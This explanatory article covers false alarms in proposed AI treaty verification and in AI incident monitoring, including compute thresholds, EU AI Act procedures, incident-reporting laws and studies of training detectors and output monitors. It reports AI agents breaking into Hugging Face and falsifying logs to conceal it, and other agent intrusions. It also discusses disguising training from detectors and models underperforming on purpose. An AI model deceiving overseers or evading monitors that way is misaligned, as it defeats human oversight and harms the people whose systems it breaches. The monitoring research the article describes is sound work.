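# False alarms in systems that watch for AI treaty violations and AI accidents

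## What would be monitored and what counts as a false alarm

A false alarm, or false positive, is an alarm that goes off when the thing it is meant to detect has not happened. Two uses of systems that watch artificial intelligence (AI) matter most. Governments may want to check whether other governments are keeping an agreement that limits advanced AI, and regulators and AI companies may want to notice an AI accident while there is still time to act. A false alarm about a treaty violation may lead to a state being accused of cheating when it kept its word. If the false alarm is about an accident, a company may shut down a system that was working properly, or a minister may be woken unnecessarily.

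### Who would watch, and for what

In a treaty, the verifier checks whether the inspected party is complying. The two would mostly argue about training, the process of making an AI model by running a huge amount of calculation that gradually changes the model's internal numbers so that it learns. Running the finished model to answer questions or do work is called inference. Proposals tend to aim at training because calculation on that scale needs a great many specialised chips, which are physical objects that people can count.

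*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) names two violations a verifier would look for: unauthorised training runs and data centres bigger than the agreement allows. A run might need authorisation because it passes a compute threshold, an amount of calculation above which the developer must declare the run, submit to monitoring or stop. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The most powerful systems of 2024 took roughly 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train.

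*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into two tasks. The verifier must check that declared computing was what the inspected party claims it was, and that there is no undeclared computing, whether in known data centres or in hidden ones. The verifier can compare its readings with a declaration, but when it looks for undeclared computing it has only traces (heat, power, missing chips), and most of the things that leave such traces are innocent.

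Accident monitoring instead means watching for AI systems that act outside their permitted scope. Agents, which take actions by themselves, such as running programs or logging in to websites, cause the most concern. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports two recent cases. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to conceal the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

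In accident monitoring, as in treaty verification, whatever is being monitored may interfere with the record, as with the falsified logs. Accident monitoring may still be somewhat easier, because a developer usually wants to know about its own accidents, while a cheating state wants to hide its violations from the verifier.

### What exists in December 2026

No treaty limiting advanced AI is in force, as far as public reports show, and the detectors for such a treaty exist mainly as proposals. The nearest thing between rival states is a planned communication channel. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. China's State Council confirmed the channel the next day but called its subject AI. *U.S. And China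 Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both official sentences.

The United States and China have agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents, but they may find it harder to agree on what counts as an incident. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the announcement, the White House gave no starting date, and nobody has specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. Until the two governments settle that, neither a true alarm nor a false alarm on the channel can be defined.

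Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA he thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA he expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. Triolo's trigger would presumably bring many more calls than Chan's, because agents could often access websites without authorisation and do no damage.

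Triolo also said that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act both contain reporting duties, though neither is a national law. In the United States, six companies have also made commitments under an accord with the White House. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* lists deadlines of 31 December 2026 for an internal team and an outside auditor, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls.

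The November diplomacy produced more announcements than substance. In a speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and described the channel as a direct line for alerts about serious incidents. Trump then met Xi in Shenzhen and came home promising "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would be or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

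Bessent also said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. If nobody monitors the agreement, there will be no false alarms, but no violations will be caught either.

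### The detectors

The proposals draw on a fairly stable list of instruments, most of them borrowed from arms control, customs work or computer security.

- Satellites can photograph specialised cooling units and the movement of equipment, and infrared sensors can pick up the heat that AI chips give off. Wasil and colleagues note that an operator could build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water.
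- Power readings, from the grid or from a meter at the site, let an analyst estimate how much calculation a data centre has done. Coarse readings may reveal only large violations.
- Customs and financial records show who is buying AI chips and where the chips are going.
- Chip records follow the hardware after delivery. A chip can prove its rough location by how quickly it answers servers around the world, and a data centre can keep a register of what each chip has been doing.
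- Security features inside the chip can log traces of its activity for confidential analysis. Baker and colleagues think these would offer the clearest view of all, but they come with unsolved technical problems, and a verifier may not trust whoever made the chip.
- Network taps and sensors sit outside the chip. A tap intercepts the data passing between chips so that the verifier can compare it with the declared work, while a sensor records physical quantities such as power use.
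- Inspectors can visit a site, count the chips, install cameras and interview staff. In a challenge inspection, one party demands the visit because it suspects a specific violation.
- Whistleblowers and intelligence services can report what no instrument sees. Wasil and colleagues suggest rewards and point to the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting sanctions. Rewards on that scale presumably also attract people who have misunderstood what they saw.
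- Monitors of model behaviour are programs, often AI models themselves, that read what an AI system is doing and flag steps outside its permission. The controls promised under the White House accord come close to this: Mediafax describes them as a way to monitor whether models follow the rules and to prevent unexpected access to digital or technical systems.

The proposals disagree about which of these methods to rely on most. Wasil and colleagues consider satellites and power monitoring a valuable starting point because a state can use them without anyone's permission. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips through their supply chain to searching for secret buildings, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run across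 many sites.

The instruments that would reveal the most are also the least ready. Physical inspections could begin at once, given access, but Scher and Thiergart expect the vast majority of the approaches they survey to need years of research first. Baker and colleagues warn that the devices on and around chips could probably still be circumvented until that research makes substantial progress. So nobody has a record of how these detectors perform under a real AI agreement, and the measured error rates come from other settings.

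### Four outcomes and an invented example

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an agreement requires its parties to declare every large training run. Its verifier screens 100,000 computing jobs a year, where a job is one piece of work on a set of chips. Of these, 10 are undeclared large training runs. The other 99,990 are harmless jobs such as declared training runs, inference, weather simulations and film effects.

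The world has few large training runs, but the example uses a figure of a hundred thousand to allow for evasion. Scher and Thiergart point out that several groups of, say, 5,000 chips might together carry out a run that none of them could manage alone, so a verifier facing a well-funded state may have to look at fairly small data centres too. The example simplifies this by treating each job separately.

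Each job has four possible outcomes, because the verifier either raises an alarm or stays silent, and the job either is or is not undeclared training.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared training (10 jobs) | Hit | Miss, or false negative |
| Harmless job (99,990 jobs) | False alarm, or false positive | Correct silence |

The detection rate is the share of real violations that set off an alarm. If the verifier catches 8 of the 10 violations, its detection rate is 80 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless jobs that set off an alarm, so it is calculated out of the 99,990. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are real, which is what an official responding to an alarm most wants to know.

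People often confuse the false-positive rate with the share of alarms that are false. A false-positive rate of 1 per cent means that 1 per cent of harmless jobs cause an alarm. The share of alarms that are false also depends on the base rate, which is the share of real violations among all monitored cases, here 10 in 100,000, or 0.01 per cent.

When the base rate of violations is low, overall accuracy is nearly worthless as a measure. If 10 jobs in 100,000 were violations, a system that never raised an alarm would be right about the other 99,990, an accuracy of 99.99 per cent, but would catch no violations. Evaluations therefore need to state the detection rate and the false-positive rate separately. The verifier can trade one against the other by moving the alarm threshold, the strength of evidence at which the system raises an alarm.

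The same terms apply to accident monitoring with little change. The cases might be an agent's working sessions, and a hit would be an alarm on a session in which the agent left its permitted scope.

The table assumes that someone eventually learns what each job was. The total of 10 violations is given in the example, but a real verifier would not know it. The verifier would know least about the violations it missed, because a successful cheat has every reason to hide them.

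### Where false alarms come from

Some false alarms happen because the instrument is wrong. A program that sorts computing jobs by their power use might label a weather simulation as AI training. Scher and Thiergart think that classifying chip activity from outside measurements such as power consumption is likely to be difficult when a state is trying to fool the classifier. Temporary access to the code would help by providing correctly labelled examples to train the classifier on. Better instruments would also reduce this kind of error.

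In other cases the instrument is right and the cause is harmless. Customs data could accurately show a sudden surge in imports of high-performance chips to a region of concern, far beyond what its declared facilities need, because a dealer is building up stock before a tariff or a company's new data centre is late. Wasil and colleagues write that such a surge would indicate non-compliance, which seems too quick. They also warn that a cheat could disguise a data centre as another high-energy facility, such as a power plant. The disguise works only if the two look alike from outside, so an honest power plant can also look like a disguised data centre. A sharper camera would not be enough to distinguish them, because the verifier needs to know something about the site that a camera cannot show.

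A version of this problem is almost built into accident monitoring. An agent in a hacking exercise is supposed to attack things, so a monitor that flags attacks will constantly raise alarms that are correct but useless. The Hugging Face intrusion happened during an exercise. A monitor needed to identify who was under attack, and a person used to alarms from exercises could easily have dismissed an alarm about the intrusion.

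The remaining false alarms come from the rule itself. A compute threshold limits calculation, but the drafters are worried about danger, and Scher and Thiergart say only that the size of a training run is sometimes a proxy for risk. Baker and colleagues make the general point that a verifier can establish beyond doubt that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train and still not know whether the rule addresses the policy concern. The same mismatch can cause a false alarm. A meteorological office might train an enormous forecasting model, pass the threshold and fail to declare it because nobody there thought the agreement had to do with weather. The detector would have worked correctly and the agreement would apply, but this is not the kind of case the drafters wanted to catch.

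The forecasting model violates the letter of the agreement but not its purpose, so whether the alarm is false depends on which reading is used. The accusing state will tend to read the letter and the accused state the purpose. The reading has to be chosen before false alarms are counted, because a verifier that always reads the letter can report a lower false-positive rate without improving anything. In the invented example, the 10 violations are runs of the kind the drafters wanted to catch, so the forecasting model counts among the 99,990 runs that are not violations, and an alarm about it is false.

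Procedural rules raise the same difficulty. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define refusing to cooperate with a check as a violation, and that verifiers could presume that a party who refuses is hiding something, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Otherwise, a cheat could avoid detection by refusing the check. But a company that refuses in order to protect its trade secrets would set off the same alarm. Better sensors would not prevent this, so the drafters would have to change the rule.

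## Writing the rule so that lawful activity does not set it off

Drafters can prevent some false alarms before monitoring begins. A compute threshold uses the number of operations in a training run as a proxy for what the finished model could do, but a large run can produce a less capable model than a small one.

### How a compute threshold goes wrong

Training a model on text takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) for each token (a short piece of text) it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The total doesn't depend on what the data are about, so the meteorological office's forecasting model can cross the threshold.

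A threshold can also miss models it was meant to catch. Suppose better methods divide the number of operations needed for a given capability by three each year. A model that takes 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the first year takes 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> in the second. If the threshold is 10<sup>25</sup>, the developer has to declare the first model but not the second, although the two are equally capable.

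Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the drafters want it to catch. If they are worried about a fixed capability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, the threshold has to fall as methods improve. If they want to supervise only the most advanced developers, it has to rise, because cheaper chips let more developers cross it every year.

### The European presumption and its rebuttal

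The European Union's AI Act is of the latter kind. It places extra duties, such as testing and incident reporting, on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition, a general-purpose model is presumed to belong to this class if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The figure was unchanged as of 27 July 2026.

The Act is aimed at models with "high-impact capabilities", which means capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. That standard rises as the best models improve, but the Act's numerical threshold stays fixed. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to the update that experts and EU governments wanted.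 Many of those models will presumably be less capable than the leading ones, which makes them false positives by the Act's own definition.

One of the law's two remedies is to apply the 10<sup>25</sup> presumption only to general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. They exclude models that meet these conditions but can do only a narrow set of tasks. Their examples, trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations, include models for chess, weather and speech transcription, and all are excluded if they are narrow. A meteorological office's forecasting model should therefore fall outside the presumption, however large it is.

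The other remedy is to let a provider argue that its model is an exception. It can do this in the notification it must send the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider bears the burden of proof. It should send actual or forecast benchmark results and is strongly advised to describe the model's design and training data. Safeguards don't count as an argument, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must show the provider a draft decision and let it respond.

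The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. Neither the guidelines' account of the procedure nor *Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition, sets a deadline for the decision, so a false positive leaves the provider of a harmless model under these duties for as long as the Commission takes. Even after the Commission accepts the arguments, the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model on other grounds.

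No decision on a rebuttal appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how many false positives the procedure has removed. The European Commission says only that its AI Office has received information from providers and held technical discussions with them since August 2025. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, which may partly explain why it has said so little.

Regulators could measure capability instead of counting operations. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research service, proposes combining scores from many benchmarks into a small number of capability measures. These would be closer to what the law is meant to regulate, but they require a model to test, whereas a developer can estimate operations before training starts. A developer could also make its model score badly on purpose.

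### Declarations and exemptions in a treaty

Treaty proposals rely more on asking permission. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone. A draft treaty on its website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the European figure. For runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a state must notify an international agency in advance, hand over the training code and give supervised access to the data. If the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the run is approved, but the agency can extend the period as often as it likes.

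The low ceiling is deliberate. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a related draft, Scher (2025) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the driver brakes early because nobody can see the edge. A low ceiling also stops many harmless runs, so the website's draft lets two-thirds of a 15-member council exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above the ceiling.

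The draft is much harsher on unauthorised runs. Anyone who develops AI without permission and over the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A meteorological office that forgot to ask permission for a run over the limits would be treated as trying to build something able to destroy humanity. The draft promises a dispute process to minimise unnecessary protective action, but adding a rebuttal clause like the European one to the assumption itself would be an easy improvement.

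### What each remedy lets through

The invented verifier screens 100,000 jobs a year, of which 10 are violations. Suppose its meter is perfect and 410 jobs cross the compute threshold, made up of the 10 violations and 400 harmless jobs. Suppose also that operators declare 360 of the harmless jobs in advance, and 25 of the remaining 40 are weather models and other science that the agreement could exempt.

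| Rule | Alarms | Real violations among them | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every job over the threshold | 410 | 10 | 2% |
| Only undeclared jobs | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Undeclared jobs, with science exempt | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| The same, after two cheats pose as scientists | 23 | 8 | 35% |

Requiring people to declare permitted runs prevents most false alarms from lawful activity, and it doesn't cause the verifier to miss violations as long as the declarations are honest. The verifier still has to check them, because a cheat could declare a forbidden run as a permitted one. The requirement also means that someone could break the rule innocently by forgetting to file a declaration.

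Exemptions let through anyone who can pass their work off as exempt. A narrower definition can miss a dangerous model even when no one is hiding anything. For example, a model that designs proteins or viruses but generates no text, images or video would not meet the European criterion for a general-purpose model, although Koonin (2026) warns in *Regulating AI Development* that large biology models are making it easier to develop dangerous pathogens.

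Rebuttal probably lets the fewest violations through, since somebody examines each case, but it works only if the accused is willing to show its evidence. A company may accept that to sell its product in Europe, but a state might rather remain under suspicion than open a military project to foreigners.

### Can any rule separate harmful work from beneficial work?

Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution, thinks that limits on AI development fail regardless of drafting choices like these. He argues that a data centre for weather modelling differs only in degree from one that trains language models, and that from outside nobody can distinguish training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented chips from running a weather forecast. He sees no AI equivalent of the enrichment plants that nuclear inspectors can visit or the materials they can count.

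Treaty proponents reply that the verifier doesn't have to judge the purpose of a run from outside. Training Koonin's model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is over the draft treaty's ceiling whatever the model is for. The draft would also require every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) to be in a declared facility. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, so that they could check from inside whether a job was training or inference. Tests would have to establish how reliably instruments can make that distinction.

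Koonin overstates his case when it comes to the largest training runs. Scher points out that one H100 chip uses about as much power as a home, so 50,000 of them use as much as a town and are hard to hide. He is less sure that anyone could find small data centres. He also concedes much of Koonin's point about purpose, since more powerful AI is both more useful and more dangerous.

The proponents' rule therefore forbids both harmful and beneficial work above a certain size, then exempts some of the beneficial work. This reduces disputes about whether an alarm was false, because even a harmless run over the ceiling is a violation, but the burden shifts to people who are barred from doing harmless runs. Koonin expects doctors, farmers and software developers to make such restraint politically unsustainable. Scher and colleagues answer that people could keep using today's AI and that narrow uses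 such as self-driving cars would be exempt. That answer is weaker when the rule blocks a better general-purpose model that would also have been better at diagnosing cancer.

Rules on research methods have the same problem. Scher and colleagues would let medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, perhaps from a list, and would treat a new method as evidence of forbidden research. An honest engineer who found a more efficient way to train a harmless model would set off a false alarm.

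### What counts as a reportable accident

The definition of an incident determines which events trigger an accident-reporting rule, just as the compute threshold determines which training runs trigger a training rule. Three laws require AI developers to report incidents, although New York's does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
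| What counts | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Close to California's list, after amendments in 2026 |
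| Who judges first | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |

The wording of the European deadline comes from the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Companies know less about an incident when they have less time to decide whether to report it, so New York's 72-hour deadline should lead to more reports that turn out to be minor than California's 15-day deadline. California's definition also limits such reports because most kinds of incident must involve actual death or injury to qualify.

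That requirement also excludes near misses, which a regulator seeking early warning would most want to know about. When agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, nobody was reported hurt, so California's clause on loss of control would not apply. The clause on deception might apply, because the agents falsified logs. But that clause excludes behaviour in a test designed to bring out deception, and it requires evidence of greater catastrophic risk, so a company could argue that it did not have to report the break-in.

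In that case the regulators found out anyway. European officials said that OpenAI voluntarily told the Commission before going public, as did Anthropic after its Claude models had hacked into three companies during tests, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Voluntary reports can make up for a narrow definition, at least while companies want to be on good terms with the regulator. The Commission has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, so it may still learn of an event that a company judged not reportable.

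No regulator appears to have published how many incident reports it has received under these laws, or how many proved minor. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish annual summaries from January 2027, but these need only contain anonymised, aggregated information, which might not include the number of false alarms. Without that number, legislators can't tell whether their definitions are too broad.

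### "Cannot rule out"

A drafter can also choose to accept false positives. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety rules. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

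OpenAI restricted Astra because tests hadn't ruled out that it was dangerous, whereas a more usual rule would restrict a model once tests showed that it was. If testers correctly gave each of ten models a 20 per cent chance of being Critical, a company following OpenAI's standard would restrict all ten and could expect eight false positives. A company that restricted only models that were more likely than not to be dangerous would restrict none and could expect to miss two dangerous ones. OpenAI's wording has the effect of accepting false positives, though the company doesn't describe its choice that way.

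The alarm led OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards.

OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet the Critical definition. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. By OpenAI's account, the August alarm was correct. But OpenAI was judging its own model, and one correct alarm is weak evidence of how often the standard would be wrong.

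OpenAI accepted false positives in the released product too. It warned that Astra's monitors might pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, and said it would keep adjusting the monitors to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

The standard suited Astra because the restrictions were temporary and OpenAI could run more tests on a model it owned. It would be a bad standard for accusing a state of hiding a data centre, because no state can prove that it has no secret building anywhere on its territory. A verifier that had to rule one out could never withdraw the alarm.

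## Measuring how often a detector is wrong

Once the drafters have defined a violation, a tester can measure the false-positive rate by running the detector on harmless cases and counting the alarms. Several research groups did this in 2026 for detectors of AI training, mostly on one or a few chips at a time. Their results depend heavily on which harmless cases they chose and what they counted as one case.

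### Labels, held-out data and units

A tester needs labelled cases, meaning cases whose true nature is known. Labelling is easy in a laboratory, because the researchers start every job themselves, but it is much harder in the field, where a verifier would have to inspect a foreign data centre to label a job that set off no alarm.

Most of these detectors are programs that learn from labelled examples. Such a program can do well on its own examples by memorising their oddities, so the tester has to score it on held-out data, which played no part in building it. If the program learned from ten minutes of a weather simulation, the eleventh minute is technically new but too similar to be much of a test. The tester learns more about how the detector would handle something unfamiliar by holding out all the data from certain runs, kinds of work or chip models.

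The tester also has to choose a unit for counting false alarms. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the power use of a whole data centre and looked for the regular pulse that training produces. They judged the readings in five-minute windows and set the alarm threshold so that 1 per cent of harmless windows would exceed it. A day contains 288 windows, so a data centre doing nothing wrong would set off about three alarms a day.

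They then combined each day's windows into a single verdict. They gave every window a score that averages no more than 1 on harmless work and is higher when the window looks more like training. They multiplied the scores together as the day went on and raised an alarm only if the product passed 1,000. If the windows are independent, harmless work has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching that figure, however long the verifier watches. There were 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated harmless days. The same underlying detector therefore had a false-positive rate of 1 per cent per window and 0.15 per cent per day.

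### Reading the chip's own counters

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran the broadest of the hardware tests. Their detector uses nine readings that Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips commonly used for AI, report once a second: how busy the processor is, how busy the memory is, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the flow of data in and out. None of these readings reveals the model or its data, which matters to companies that want to keep them secret.

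The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a large data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 in which they tried to disguise the training as something else. The other 537 runs were harmless. In 352 of them the chip ran inference, and in 185 it sat idle or did work such as scientific simulation, video rendering or cryptocurrency mining.

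Their detector is a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees. The trees use numbers that summarise a 30-second window of readings, such as the average power draw and how regularly it rises and falls. The researchers divided the runs into five groups, trained the detector on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every group. They kept all the windows from a run in the same group, so the detector was never tested on a run that was also in its training data.

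The detector classified 98.2 per cent of 26,496 windows correctly, with a detection rate of 98.9 per cent and a false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent. The windows overlapped, and a new one started every 15 seconds, or 240 times an hour. If a verifier treated every flagged window as an alarm, one chip doing the same mix of harmless work would set off about seven false alarms an hour.

A simpler detector that flagged any job with a high ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic would probably do much worse. Training has a high ratio because it does a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data it fetches from memory. But when Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 harmless configurations on one chip, 101 of them (35 per cent) fell within the range typical of training. They picked awkward configurations on purpose, so 35 per cent is not an estimate for ordinary work, but the result shows why they needed a detector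 that follows the readings over time.

The detector's score changed with what the researchers held out.

| What the detector had not met before | Result |
|---|---|
| New runs of undisguised work, on familiar GPU models | 100% classified correctly |
| A GPU model | 100% on eight of the nine models, slightly less on the B200 |
| A kind of undisguised work | 97.6% classified correctly, on average |
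| A family of disguises | 92.2% detected, on average over 20 families |
| The two families of disguise whose designers could study the detector | 43% and 87% detected |

Rahman and Tajdari give 99.4 per cent for the B200 in one place and 99.8 per cent in another. Their detector's detection rate was below 90 per cent for five of the 20 families of disguise, but rose to 100 per cent for every family once the detector had learned from examples of that family. Even without such examples, it detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training spread over several chips.

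The perfect score on undisguised work is hard to reconcile with a false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent, because all the harmless work was undisguised. One likely explanation is that the 3.06 per cent comes from a detector that was also trained on examples of disguised training. Disguised training resembles harmless work, so a detector that can catch it will presumably flag some harmless work too.

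### A probe on the power cable

An operator who controls a chip's software might forge the chip's readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) therefore measured the chip from outside. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, another Nvidia data-centre chip, and took about 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work: 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of non-AI work.

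Their detector sorted recordings into those three classes with 97 per cent accuracy, on families of language models that were new to it. A program that always answered "training" would have scored 55 per cent, because training made up that share of the recordings.

An accuracy of 97 per cent doesn't determine the false-positive rate. It means the detector mislabelled about 28 of 930 recordings. If all 28 were harmless recordings labelled as training, the false-positive rate would be 28 out of 420 harmless recordings, or nearly 7 per cent. If the detector had only missed some training and confused inference with non-AI work, the rate would be zero, because neither mistake labels a harmless recording as training.

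Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of disguised training, using four kinds of disguise. When they tested the detector on a kind of disguise it had not learned from, it caught at least 99 per cent of the training for three of the four kinds, and between 48 and 88 per cent for the other.

To catch more of those cases, they added a rule that changes the detector's label from inference to training if the current contains a brief dip of the sort that training produces. The rule raised the detection rate for the difficult disguise to at least 98 per cent. They used the undisguised recordings to choose how deep the dip had to be, setting the limit just high enough that the rule flagged no additional harmless ones. This choice guaranteed that the rule would cause no extra false alarms on those recordings.

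They then did the more honest test, which was to set the limit using some of the undisguised recordings and count false alarms on the rest. The extra false alarms depended on which version of the detector they used:

- 0.6 percentage points for a version that had learned only from undisguised work;
- 2.5 points for a version that had also learned from three of the disguises;
- 1.4 points for a version that had learned from all four disguises but faced unfamiliar language models.

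An increase of 2.5 percentage points in the false alarm rate means one more false alarm for every 40 harmless recordings. A report that a detector caused no false alarms is weaker evidence if its designers chose the threshold using the same data they tested it on.

### Monitors that read what a model writes

Accident monitors pose the same measurement problem, but with text instead of electric current. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that watch a language model's output as it appears, so that somebody can stop the model before it finishes. After each step, a second program scores how safe the output looks so far. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold.

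One definition of false-alarm risk is the probability that the monitor raises an alarm at any point in a safe output. This is stricter than counting each step separately, because it treats the whole output as one unit, however long it is. If every step of a safe conversation had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing an alarm, a 20-step conversation would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one.

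The designer first decides how much risk is acceptable, say 5 per cent, and collects labelled safe outputs that played no part in building the monitor. The designer then looks for the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

(false alarms + 1) / (safe outputs + 1) ≤ 5%.

With 100 safe outputs, the threshold may cause at most 4 false alarms, because (4 + 1)/(100 + 1) is just under 5 per cent and 6/101 is over it. The added 1 allows for the next output also causing a false alarm. With 10 safe outputs, no threshold qualifies, because even zero false alarms would give 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

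This method keeps the risk within the limit on average, over all the sets of examples the designer might have collected. If the designer collected unusually easy examples, the risk could still exceed the limit. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter method, which keeps the risk within the limit for all but a chosen small fraction of such sets. It usually needs more examples and makes the monitor less sensitive.

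They tested both methods on solutions to mathematics problems, where "unsafe" meant wrong, and on two collections of harmful and harmless text. The false-alarm rates stayed within the limits. One version of a more complex alternative method exceeded its limits of 5 and 10 per cent in one of the mathematics experiments.

Detection was less dependable. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful outputs in one collection of text, where the scoring program had learned from the same kind of data, but fewer than 80 per cent in the other, where it hadn't. In a mathematics experiment with a false-alarm limit of about 30 per cent, a purpose-built scoring program let the monitors catch more than 90 per cent of the wrong answers. When the researchers replaced it with the language model's own confidence in its words, which needs no separate scoring program, the monitors caught about half. Calibration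 can hold false alarms to a limit, but a monitor with a poor signal will miss more.

The limits in that mathematics experiment ranged from 5 to 50 per cent. Even 5 per cent would mean interrupting one safe output in 20, which users of a popular product would presumably not tolerate. The method also assumes that future outputs resemble the calibration examples, which will become less true as people find new uses for a model.

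A developer with a monitor in use can measure its false-positive rate directly by reviewing only the sessions it interrupts, as long as nearly all sessions are harmless. OpenAI could use this method to estimate how often Astra's monitors interrupt legitimate work. Suppose a monitor interrupts 2,000 of a million sessions and reviewers find that 1,900 of the interruptions were unjustified. The false-positive rate is then about 1,900 in a million, or 0.19 per cent. To estimate how many harmful sessions the monitor missed, reviewers would have to search the other 998,000 sessions.

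A false-alarm rate measured on people's real work is more useful than one measured in a laboratory. But the developer decides which interruptions were justified, and can make the rate look smaller by dividing by messages instead of sessions. A published rate should include its unit and an explanation of who labelled the interruptions.

### What an error-free test can prove

Suppose a detector raises no alarm in *n* harmless cases. Its true false-positive rate may still be above zero, because the tester may have been lucky. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarms at all is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

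(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true error rate were higher than 3/*n*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent tests would be less than 5%.

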